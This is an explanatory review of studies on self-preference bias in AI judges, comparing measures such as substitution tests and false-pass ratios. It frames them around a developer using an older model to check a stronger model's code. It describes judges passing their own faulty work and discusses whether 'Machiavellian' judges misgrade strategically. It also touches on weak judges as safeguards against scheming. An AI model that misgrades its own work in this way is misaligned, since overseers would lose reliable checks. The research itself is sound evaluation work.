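Here a is the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better, h is how often it picks itself when its answer is worse, and m is how often it picks itself when its answer is better. The first term covers cases where the judge wrongly picks its own answer, and the second covers cases where it wrongly rejects it. In the example, both terms are 0.15. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on h, which is essentially what Chen and colleagues call harmful self-preference.

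### Why a wrong answer can win without favouritism

A high value of h does not prove that a judge favours itself. A judge that chose between A and B by tossing a coin would still pick its own wrong answer half the time, so the baseline for h is well above zero.

Selecting the questions that the judge answered wrong makes this worse, because the judge likely cannot grade them well. Roytburg and colleagues compare the judge to a student who fails a question on a written exam and then sees it again as multiple choice. The student may guess or rely on something superficial, such as which option sounds more confident.

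A judge may also be sure of a wrong answer. Suppose it works out that the answer to a maths problem is 36, when it is really 48. The judge will tend to pick an answer of 36 over one of 48, whoever wrote them. If it wrote the 36 itself, the mistake will look like self-preference.

Judges make many mistakes even when none of the answers is their own. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two smaller models' answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders. GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of the 20 trials. In one example, GPT-4 could solve an elementary problem when asked separately but got it wrong when shown other models' answers.

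### The substitution test

Roytburg and colleagues deal with this by taking the judge's own answer out of the comparison. Their test works like this:

1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer is wrong and a reference model's answer is right.
2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it picks its own.
3. Find other models that also got the question wrong, and put their answers in place of the judge's. Record the average probability that the judge picks one of these substitutes over the same right answer.
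4. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the differences over all such questions.

The result is the judge's surplus preference for itself:

surplus = average of [P(picks its own wrong answer) − P(picks a substitute's wrong answer)]

For tasks without an answer key, an answer counts as "wrong" if it was worse than the reference model's. A statistical test then checks whether the surplus is reliably above zero.

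In the earlier maths problem, the judge answered 36 and the reference model correctly answered 48. With invented probabilities, the judge has a 70% chance of picking its own answer when it comes first and a 50% chance when it comes second, an average of 60%. Two other models, the substitutes, also got the problem wrong. The judge has a 50% chance of picking the first substitute's answer over the correct one and a 40% chance of picking the second's, an average of 45%. The surplus is 15 percentage points. With only the answer key, a researcher would have attributed all 60 points to harmful self-preference, but the substitutes show that 45 of them would probably have been there anyway.

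The real figures for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 are 54.1% for its own wrong answers and 34.1% for the substitutes, a surplus of 20.0 points. Chen and colleagues' 86% was calculated differently, so the 54.1% does not correct it. Chen and colleagues count final verdicts and give each opponent equal weight, whereas Roytburg and colleagues average the probabilities behind the verdicts. Their rerun also had only 20 wrong answers from this model, so the true surplus could be noticeably larger or smaller.

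### What survives, by model size

Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to the experiments of four earlier papers. One of the benchmarks was AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions for chat assistants. It has no answer key, so a majority vote of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) provided the gold labels. Six sizes of Qwen2.5 each compared their own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This gives the cleanest comparison by size because the reference model was the same for all six.

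| Judge, on AlpacaEval | Picks its own worse answer | Picks a substitute's worse answer | Surplus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The raw rate in the first column of figures makes the smallest model look the most biased and the largest look the least biased, but the surplus reverses that order. The smallest model judges at close to chance, picking the worse answer about half the time regardless of which model wrote it. The 32-billion-parameter model is a much better judge, but it picks the worse answer more than twice as often when that answer is its own.

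It is possible that some of the surplus at 32 billion parameters comes from faulty labels. The three models that supplied the labels may not be much better than the judge, so some of its supposedly wrong picks may have been right. But the surplus also rises with size on MMLU, where an answer key supplies the labels:

| Surplus (points) | MMLU | MATH500 | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.8 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
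| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.1 | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.3 | 20.0 | 10.3 |

The rise on the other two benchmarks is uneven, though the largest model has the largest surplus on both. The Llama judges show a similar rise on MMLU, from −12.6 points at 3 billion parameters to 23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. But on MATH500 all four of them have a negative surplus, meaning they picked substitutes' wrong answers slightly more often than their own. Only two of the eleven judges have a statistically significant surplus on MATH500, compared with seven each on MMLU and MBPP+.

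The test found no self-preference in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo when they compared news summaries. Both models picked substitutes' worse summaries more often than their own, by 18 to 23 points. Across all the benchmarks, 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and benchmark have a surplus significantly above zero, compared with about three expected by chance if no judge favoured itself.

A surplus can arise because a judge believes its own answer is correct, even if it doesn't favour its own authorship. If the judge answered 36 and the substitute answered 52, a judge that believes 36 is correct will pick its own answer more often. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by allowing only substitutes that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over the three benchmarks with answer keys, the surplus was still 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B. Agreement with the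 final answer therefore can't explain the whole surplus, although the judge might still prefer the steps it took to get there.

The substitutes could also be better or worse than the judge's own answers, even if all of them lost to the reference answer. A much worse substitute would be easier to reject and inflate the surplus. Roytburg and colleagues found that the models supplying the substitutes won about as often as the judges did, which makes a large mismatch unlikely overall. This evidence is less reassuring on open-ended tasks, where the labels don't record how much worse one answer is than another.

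### What the 89.6% figure means

Roytburg and colleagues sum up their results with a figure of 89.6%, but they describe it differently in the abstract and the introduction. A reader of the abstract could easily conclude that the statistically significant results contain 89.6% of all the self-preference that earlier studies measured. In the introduction, they attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, which is nearly the opposite.

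The results support the introduction. For every judge and benchmark, Roytburg and colleagues list the percentage by which the raw rate falls when they subtract the rate for substitutes. For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, the rate falls by 63%, from 54.1 to 20.0. Excluding the news summaries, the average fall across the remaining 50 combinations is 89.6%. This also agrees with the paper's conclusion, which puts the remainder at 10.4%.

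This average does not mean that self-preference is a tenth as common as people thought, because it counts every combination equally, whether the combination includes 20 wrong answers or more than 2,000. Some falls are larger than 100% because the judge picked substitutes more often than itself. Counting those as exactly 100% would lower the average to about 85%. A judge that chooses at random also contributes a fall of 100%, although its raw rate of 50% was never good evidence of self-preference.

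The average also hides the judges with the clearest self-preference. For Qwen2.5-32B on AlpacaEval, the raw rate falls by only 47%, so more than half of it remains. A developer choosing a judge would learn more from each candidate's surplus on similar work than from the average over 50 combinations.

The test may remove more than uncertainty, because a judge that is confidently wrong would pick a substitute's mistake as readily as one that is guessing. As evidence for uncertainty, Roytburg and colleagues report that judges were about as unsure when comparing substitutes as when comparing their own answers, but they call this analysis preliminary. "Poor judgement" is a safer description because it covers both guessing and confident error.

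### Newer judges and pass-or-fail grading

Both studies used pairwise comparison and tested mostly models from 2024. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on pass-or-fail grading, which is closer to how a developer might review code. They divided each judge's false pass rate on its own outputs by its average false pass rate on the outputs of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even if the judge is equally lenient with every model.

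One of the benchmarks Pombal and colleagues used was LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The judges read a program and decided whether it would pass a given test, and the researchers checked the verdicts against the real test results. Eight of the twelve judges had a ratio significantly above 1. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. On IFEval, where the criteria are simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were close to 1 or too uncertain to distinguish from 1.

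A ratio of 20 may be less serious than it sounds, because a ratio can be very large when the false pass rate on other models' work is very small. GPT-5 gave the correct verdict on 97% of all LiveCodeBench tests. The ratio still means that GPT-5's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it checks its own code.

Pombal and colleagues considered whether strong models' mistakes are simply harder to spot. They grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them and recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the two hardest groups, 7 in the next, and zero in the easiest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio stayed above 1 in every group. For GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the ratio fell from 6 overall to about 1 in the hardest group, so difficulty probably explains a good part of its result.

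This check is weaker than the substitution test in one respect, because it uses the average difficulty for twelve judges and a problem may be difficult for one judge in particular. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing a program and again when grading it, the program may pass even though most other judges would easily find the fault. The substitution test comes closer to ruling this out because it uses another wrong answer to the same question. Nobody has yet published that test for GPT-5, so it is unclear how much of the ratio comes from GPT-5 favouring its own work.

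### Both errors are misgrading

Chen and colleagues' results and the substitution test are compatible. When a strong judge picks its own answer, it usually does so because that answer is right. When the answer is wrong, much of what looks like self-preference is poor judgement on a hard question, and the judge would often have picked another model's wrong answer too. Some judges, especially the larger Qwen models, still prefer their own wrong answers once this is accounted for. Neither study covers pairs in which both answers are equally good, or shows whether the remaining preference depends on self-recognition.

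Poor judgement and self-preference both cause misgrading, but the developer needs to know which is responsible to decide what to change. Having a different model of similar ability grade the work should remove most of the surplus but leave the errors that come from poor judgement. A judge that is better at the task, or perhaps one that reasons before its verdict, could reduce those errors. A judge can also be poor without showing self-preference. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B has almost no surplus but picks the worse answer about half the time, while Qwen2.5-32B has the largest surplus of the six Qwen judges but makes far fewer mistakes, even on its own answers.

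In the running example, the older model grades code that the newest model wrote, so the developer should pay more attention to how often the older model accepts other models' mistakes than to its preference for its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted such mistakes about a third of the time on maths problems it had got wrong itself.

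## Whether weaker judges favour themselves less

Weaker judges favoured themselves less in some tests, but tests on a wider range of models don't show such a simple relationship. Chen and colleagues found that better models often picked their own wrong answers more readily than weaker ones did, and in Roytburg and colleagues' tests the larger Qwen models showed the clearest self-preference. An inability argument already gives a developer a reason to prefer a weak judge, because a weak model is less likely to be able to scheme. If weak judges also generally favoured themselves less, choosing one would reduce both risks.

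### Twenty judges and answers of equal quality

Yang and colleagues had 20 models, ranging from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, answer the same 100 questions from AlpacaEval. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10, and two answers to the same question counted as equally good if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. For example, when asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking both recommended soaking it in a bag of vinegar, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

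Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, replying with a single letter. It saw every pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked its own answer both times. A judge may also pick its own answer because it likes a certain writing style, whoever uses it, so Yang and colleagues measured a baseline as well. They took pairs of other models' answers that were about as good as the judge's own, named one answer in each pair as the target, and recorded how often the judge picked the target in both orders. The bias is the difference between the two rates:

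bias = (share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times) − (share of other models' pairs in which it picks the target both times)

A separate test checked whether each model could judge at all. It used 100 pairs in which one answer had scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other. The table shows nine of the 20 models.

| Judge | Parameters | Picks own answer both times | Baseline | Bias | Correct on clear pairs |
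|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 560 billion | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 | 82% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 59.8% | 41.8% | +0.181 | 78% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 billion | 56.8% | 41.6% | +0.152 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 671 billion | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 | 51% |
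| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 2.0% | 8.0% | −0.060 | 77% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | undisclosed | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 | 84% |

Of the 20 models, LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest bias and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest. Eight models clearly favoured their own answers, nine clearly favoured other models' answers, and three had a bias too close to zero to tell which they favoured.

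Neither a model's size nor its judging ability predicts well how much it favours its own answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V3-0324 have the same number of parameters, but only V3.2 strongly prefers its own answers. The smaller Gemma model favours itself slightly more than the larger one, while the largest Llama model disfavours itself the most. Across all 20 models, the correlation between bias and accuracy on the clear pairs is about 0.17, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

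The results by type of task are less reliable than the overall figures, because Yang and colleagues report them in two tables that disagree. For text generation, one table lists Qwen3-235B-Thinking's bias as 0.86 and the other lists it as 0.336.

These results depend on the two scoring models correctly judging which answers are equally good. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, a fair result given that Yang and colleagues deliberately chose close cases. But the two scoring models typically differed by about half a point on the same answer, twice the largest gap at which two answers count as equal. If both models underrate LongCat's answers, some of LongCat's apparent bias towards its own answers is accurate judgement.

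### The "Machiavellian" label

Yang and colleagues use the term "Machiavellian Judges" for the six models that were at least 80% accurate on the clear pairs and had a bias above 0.08. They describe such judges as able to assess quality accurately while "strategically exhibiting self-preference". A developer worried about scheming could take this as evidence that these models misgrade on purpose.

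The experiment did not test for strategy. The judges did not know who had written the answers, gave no reasons, and had nothing to gain from a particular verdict. The experiment also does not show a judge recognising the better answer and then rejecting it, because accuracy was measured on pairs with a large difference in quality and bias on pairs with almost none. A judge that simply prefers its own style would get the same label.

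The baseline doesn't rule out that explanation, although Yang and colleagues say it removes general preferences for style or length. Their formula counts every pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer taking a turn as the target. If the judge sticks to one answer in both orders, it picks the target in one of the two counts. If its verdict changes with the order, it picks the target in neither. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a stable verdict, whatever its tastes. (Yang and colleagues ran only a sample of these pairs, so the published baselines should match this approximately.)

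Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer and also writes long answers. Its baseline is 50%, because it always gives a stable verdict. If its own answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs, its bias is 0.30, almost as high as LongCat's, even though it would treat an equally long answer from any other model the same way.

### Why a score near zero can mislead

Llama-3.2-3B has the bias closest to zero in the table, at −0.001, because it almost always chose the same slot. It picked its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of cases, or about seven of its 1,004 pairs, and it picked the target in the baseline pairs just as rarely. A judge choosing at random would have picked its own answer in both orders about 25% of the time, so this model was not choosing at random.

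The measure cannot detect self-preference in such a judge. A baseline of 0.7% means the judge gave a stable verdict on about 1.4% of pairs. If it was equally stable when judging its own answers, its bias had to fall between −0.007 and +0.007, however strongly it favoured or disfavoured them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a stable verdict on about 84% of pairs, so its bias could have been anywhere from −0.42 to +0.42.

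The same effect makes other unstable judges look less biased than they are. On the same assumption, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own answer in about one in eight of its stable verdicts, compared with nearly one in four for Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though Llama's bias of −0.060 is much closer to zero than Claude's.

Yang and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, so they tested accuracy separately. They call any model below 80% on the clear pairs an "Incompetent Randomizer" and treat its bias as practically meaningless. Seven models fall into this group, including Llama-3.2-3B and two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, which scored 55% and 51%. The reasoning models' scores are surprisingly low for their ability, perhaps partly because they had to reply with a single letter. GLM-4.5-Air scored 52%, yet its baseline implies a stable verdict on more than four-fifths of the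 close pairs. A judge that consistent on close pairs should not be guessing on clear ones, so one of those figures is probably wrong.

A biased judge can also look neutral because its own answers are weak. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from the same four families. The judges graded answers from other models in their own family rather than their own answers, but the same calculation would apply to self-preference. The judge from the Yi family looked neutral because it gave Yi answers an average support of 0.497, on a scale where 1 means winning every comparison, and gave the other families' answers 0.501. But the other three judges gave the Yi answers only 0.421, because they were the weakest of the four. The Yi judge rated these weak answers as about average, which favoured them by 0.076.

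The Qwen judge looked heavily biased in the same simple comparison, rating Qwen answers at 0.620 and the rest at 0.460. But the other judges also rated the Qwen answers highly, at 0.544, so the Qwen judge's real excess was 0.076, the same as Yi's. A developer relying on the simple comparison would have wrongly chosen Yi as the fairer judge. Awuni and colleagues add that 55.4% of verdicts changed when they swapped the order of the answers. They counted those cases as ties, which cancels position bias but also discards any favouritism the judge would have shown in them.

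### The gold-judgement score by size, version and reasoning

*Beyond the Surface* reached a conclusion that appears to contradict Roytburg and colleagues, namely that larger models are less biased towards themselves. Its measure compares a judge with three gold judges, the same models whose majority vote Roytburg and colleagues used on AlpacaEval:

gold-judgement score = (share of questions on which the judge picks its own answer) − (share on which the gold judges pick it)

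On AlpacaEval, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the opponent, the score was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. When the basic versions of two Llama-3.1 models judged their own answers against each other's, the score was 21.6 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The paper therefore recommends using larger models as judges.

Much of the difference probably comes from poor judgement. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answer 50% of the time. If its answers deserve to win 8% of the time, which is plausible for a model as small as Qwen2.5-0.5B against one 140 times its size, its score will be 50 − 8 = 42 points, almost exactly what Qwen2.5-0.5B scored. Roytburg and colleagues found that, against the same opponent, this model picked the worse answer just as often when a substitute had written it as when it had written the answer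 itself.

The choice of opponent matters for the same reason. The coin-tossing judge would score zero against an equally good model and below zero against a much weaker one. On Yang and colleagues' measure it would always score about zero, because it would pick its own answer and the target equally often. A very weak judge can therefore look extremely biased in one study and fair in another without behaving differently.

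*Beyond the Surface* also compares models before and after post-training, the later training stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.6 before post-training and 0.2 after. A model can evidently score high without post-training, but the drop doesn't prove that post-training removes self-preference, because a model that has only learned to predict text may be bad at following grading instructions.

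For reasoning ability, the paper compares three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Judge | Picks its own answer | Gold judges pick it | Score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (ordinary) | 62.8% | 60.2% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 53.8% | 49.0% | 4.8 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 93.0% | 92.4% | 0.6 |

One reasoning model scored higher than the ordinary model and the other scored lower. These differences are too small to interpret, since each figure is based on about 500 questions and the gold judges agreed with human annotators on only 74% of a sample of 100.

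Pombal and colleagues tested the same models at different levels of reasoning. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 84% accurate at its default setting and passed its own bad outputs about as often as other models' (a ratio of 0.98). With high reasoning effort, its accuracy rose to 92%, but the ratio also rose, to 1.63. The extra reasoning seems to have removed more of Claude's errors on other models' work than on its own. GPT-5 showed no clear change.

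### Models released in 2026

The medical test by Ansari and colleagues allows a more recent comparison because it includes a higher-tier and a lower-tier model from each of four developers. Places in the table run from 1 (best) to 8 and are approximate, calculated from the published win rates and differences.

| Judge | Tier | Place it gave its own answers | Place the other judges gave them | Difference |
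|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | higher | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | lower | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | higher | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | lower | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | higher | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | lower | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | higher | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | lower | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

The higher-tier model favoured itself more in three of the four families. Google's models were the exception, but the other judges preferred Flash's answers to Pro's, so Pro may not be the stronger model on this task. The same three families showed this pattern in a second experiment, where the models judged full consultations with simulated patients, but the differences were smaller.

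Claude Opus 5's figure understates its preference. The other judges already placed its answers second on average, so the largest possible difference was about 1, and it came very close to that. Qwen3.8-27B could have had a much larger difference, but it ranked its own answers nearly as low as the other judges did, for a difference of 0.32. Random ranking would have placed its answers at 4.5 on average, for a difference of about 2.5, so its low figure didn't come from ranking at random, whereas Llama-3.2-3B's came from choosing by position.

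This is probably the best evidence that a weaker judge favours itself less, but it covers only four pairs of models and has no gold labels. The pattern also fails for judges that grade work involving images. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), every model tested favoured itself. The preference was relatively strong in both Gemma3-4B and the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and relatively weak in GPT-4o.

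### What a weaker judge costs

Even if a weaker judge favours itself less, the people relying on it still need to know how often it approves bad work. Pombal and colleagues published these rates for LiveCodeBench, the programming test they used.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | False pass rate, own programs | False pass rate, unrelated models' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46% | 13.9% | 9.0% |
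| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 79% | 30.4% | 28.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% |

GPT-5 has by far the largest relative self-preference, and Gemma 3 27B has almost none. But Gemma passes about half of all bad programs, whoever wrote them, while GPT-5 passes 38% of its own. A developer who replaced GPT-5 with Gemma to check GPT-5's code would remove the self-preference but probably approve more faulty code. The true gap between the two judges on GPT-5's code could be wider than these averages, because GPT-5's mistakes are likely to be harder to spot than those of most models.

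Changing to another strong judge works better. GPT-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pass 3.3% and 16.6% of unrelated models' bad programs, both well below the rate at which GPT-5 passes its own. Sonnet is the safer comparison, since GPT-oss-120B comes from the same developer as GPT-5. Even a strong judge avoids self-preference when it grades another model's work. The older model in the running example already grades only the newest model's code, so the developer gains nothing if the older model favours itself less.

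A weak judge can have a low false pass rate and still be inaccurate. Gemma 3 4B passes only 9% of unrelated models' bad programs, fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 does, but it also fails most of the good ones, so it is right less than half the time overall. In the running example, a person checks everything the older model flags. A judge like Gemma 3 4B would flag most of the newest model's good work along with the bad, so the person would have to read nearly all of it.

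## Why a judge favours its own text

A judge has no memory of writing an answer. It reads the answer in a new prompt, like any other text, so a preference for its own work must come from the text itself or from how the prompt presents it. The judge may recognise the text as its own, find the wording familiar, agree with the answer, or grade more leniently when the conversation presents the work as something it has just done. These causes require different abilities, so a weak judge may be affected by some and not others.

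### Recognising its own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 2,000 news articles. They then showed each model pairs of unlabelled summaries, one its own and the other by another model or a person. They asked each model which summary it had written and, in a separate prompt, which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could reliably distinguish its summaries only from human ones.

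*AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, describes this kind of recognition as identifying a text's author from its statistical regularities rather than from recall. To do this, a model needs some usable information about how its writing differs from that of similar models.

To test whether recognition causes preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify which of two summaries each model had written itself. After training on 500 articles, both models were more than 90% accurate. Their preference for their own summaries increased roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them, even when the training and test articles came from different collections.

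Training on any task might have changed the models' preferences, so Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and trained some to answer at random or always with "1". These copies showed the same relationship between recognition and preference, even though their training had nothing to do with authorship. The researchers also found that the training had not made the models write better summaries, since judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training.

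In another test, researchers labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one collection of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary with their own name. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either. A label can therefore sway some judges, but this test can't show whether a judge recognises its own text without a label.

Panickssery and colleagues say their results support the causal explanation but do not prove it. They did not check which summaries were better, so some of the preference may have been deserved. This would fit Roytburg and colleagues' substitution test, which found no self-preference in either GPT model on the same collections of articles.

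Panickssery and colleagues also point out that a model can prefer its own text without recognising it, so self-preference is not evidence of self-recognition. For example, a judge that writes and prefers long answers may do no better than chance when asked which answer it wrote.

### Claiming the better text

The link between recognition and preference could also run in the opposite direction. A judge that can't recognise its own text might answer the authorship question by picking the better summary. If its own summary is better in 70% of pairs, it would score 70% on both recognition and preference. A researcher who compared several such judges would find a perfect correlation between the two scores, even though none of the judges could recognise its own text.

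When Davidson and colleagues asked models in 2024 to identify their own answers, the models chose the one that seemed best, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in 21 models in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*. The models identified their own text almost perfectly when the other author was a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it was a stronger one. In pairwise tests, differences in recognition accounted for 61 to 89% of the variation in how often models preferred their own text, depending on the type of task.

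To allow for this, St. Amand and colleagues estimated how each model would do against an equally capable author. In the standard pairwise format, 17 of 23 set-ups were still reliably better than chance (some models were tested both with and without reasoning). Accuracy was closer to chance when a model saw only one text at a time, which is how a judge usually reviews code. *Know Thyself?* (2025) also tested ten models on single texts, and St. Amand and colleagues report that those models mostly credited the text to well-known model families, regardless of who wrote it.

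The same difficulty affects a result from Pombal and colleagues, who asked nine open judges whether each program they graded was their own. When a judge correctly claimed a program, it was 1.88 times as likely to wrongly pass a test as it was with unrelated models' programs. When it failed to recognise its program, the ratio was 0.72. A judge that mistakes a faulty program for a good one may be more likely both to pass it and to claim it, so the difference may not be due to recognition.

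Training experiments provide better evidence about cause. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to recognise their own text, and the median rate at which they preferred that text rose by 25 percentage points in pairwise tests, but by only 7 points when they judged one text at a time. The training also made models more likely to rank their own answers highly on AlpacaEval. However, the prompts for judging authorship and quality were nearly identical, so the models may partly have learned to choose a certain kind of text whatever the question.

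In the running example, the older model grades code from the newest model, which is stronger. If the older model judges authorship by quality, it may often mistake the newest model's code for its own. Any favouritism based on authorship would then benefit the newest model.

### Familiar wording

A judge could also favour its own text because the wording is familiar. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a particular model. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then choosing one. For a finished text of n tokens, where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually appear,

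perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If four tokens each have a probability of 1/2, their perplexity is 2. Replacing one of them with a token with a probability of 1/32 raises the perplexity to 4, if the other probabilities stay the same. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it by choosing tokens to which it assigned high probability.

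Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this explanation on 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which people had compared two models' answers. GPT-4 showed the most self-preference of the eight models tested as judges. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

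The researchers then grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and recorded which answer each judge chose. They could do this for six older open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Four of the six preferred the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For those four, it made little difference whether either answer was their own. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference may be a preference for familiar text.

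The data don't fully support this conclusion. Perplexities were unavailable for GPT-4, the judge with the most self-preference. One of the four models that strongly preferred predictable text, oasst-pythia-12b, tended to underrate its own answers, even though they were more predictable to it than other models' answers. Familiarity can make a judge favour its own text, but something else can evidently outweigh that effect.

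Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have favoured answers that followed its own policies. When asked to list some blue items, GPT-4 first explained that as a language model it could not see physical objects, and then gave a list. GPT-3.5 gave only a list. The human rater preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. The same training may have taught GPT-4 both to write such explanations and to favour them when grading.

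Newer tests suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's own text with other familiar text by looking only at the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to that judge. On the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to wrongly pass their own work as other work. The ratio was 1.03 on a medical benchmark and 0.94 on simple instructions, but these judges had shown little self-preference on those tasks to begin with.

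*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied a different bias, a judge's preference for English answers over Chinese ones. The correlation between perplexity and the judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation. The judge still favoured English when the two answers were equally predictable.

### Synonyms and paraphrases

If a judge favours its own text because it recognises it or finds the wording familiar, changing a few words should weaken that preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each model chose an option and briefly explained why. The judge then compared its own answer with another model's. Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

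The judge was much more likely to choose its own wrong answer if it also claimed to have written it (a correlation of 0.63). A separate model then replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. Human raters found the two versions equally good, but the judges became less likely to say they had written the answer and less likely to choose it when it was wrong. The table shows four other judges that Mahbub and Feng tested.

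| Judge | Recognises own answer, before → after | Picks own wrong answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.3% → 7.1% | 73.2% → 66.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.0% → 65.9% | 71.2% → 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.2% → 72.9% | 71.7% → 68.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% → 42.8% | 39.4% → 36.1% |

Mistral-Small almost never recognised its own answer, yet when that answer was wrong, the model still picked it nearly three-quarters of the time. It also responded most to the synonyms, although its recognition barely changed.

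Mahbub and Feng found that replacing words with synonyms affected judges more when they graded their own answers than when they graded two other models' answers. They took this as evidence that the effect came from judges recognising their own text rather than from lower quality. The result does argue against lower quality, but familiarity also predicts it and may be a better explanation than recognition. A synonym usually makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, whereas other models' answers were less familiar to the judge to begin with.

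Mahbub and Feng also rewrote programs in a different style without changing what they did. When only GPT-3.5 Turbo's program was correct, Llama-3.3-70B chose it 22.7% of the time before its own program was rewritten and 54.5% afterwards. Its ability to recognise its own program hardly changed, going from 13.6% to 14.3%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 22 cases, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

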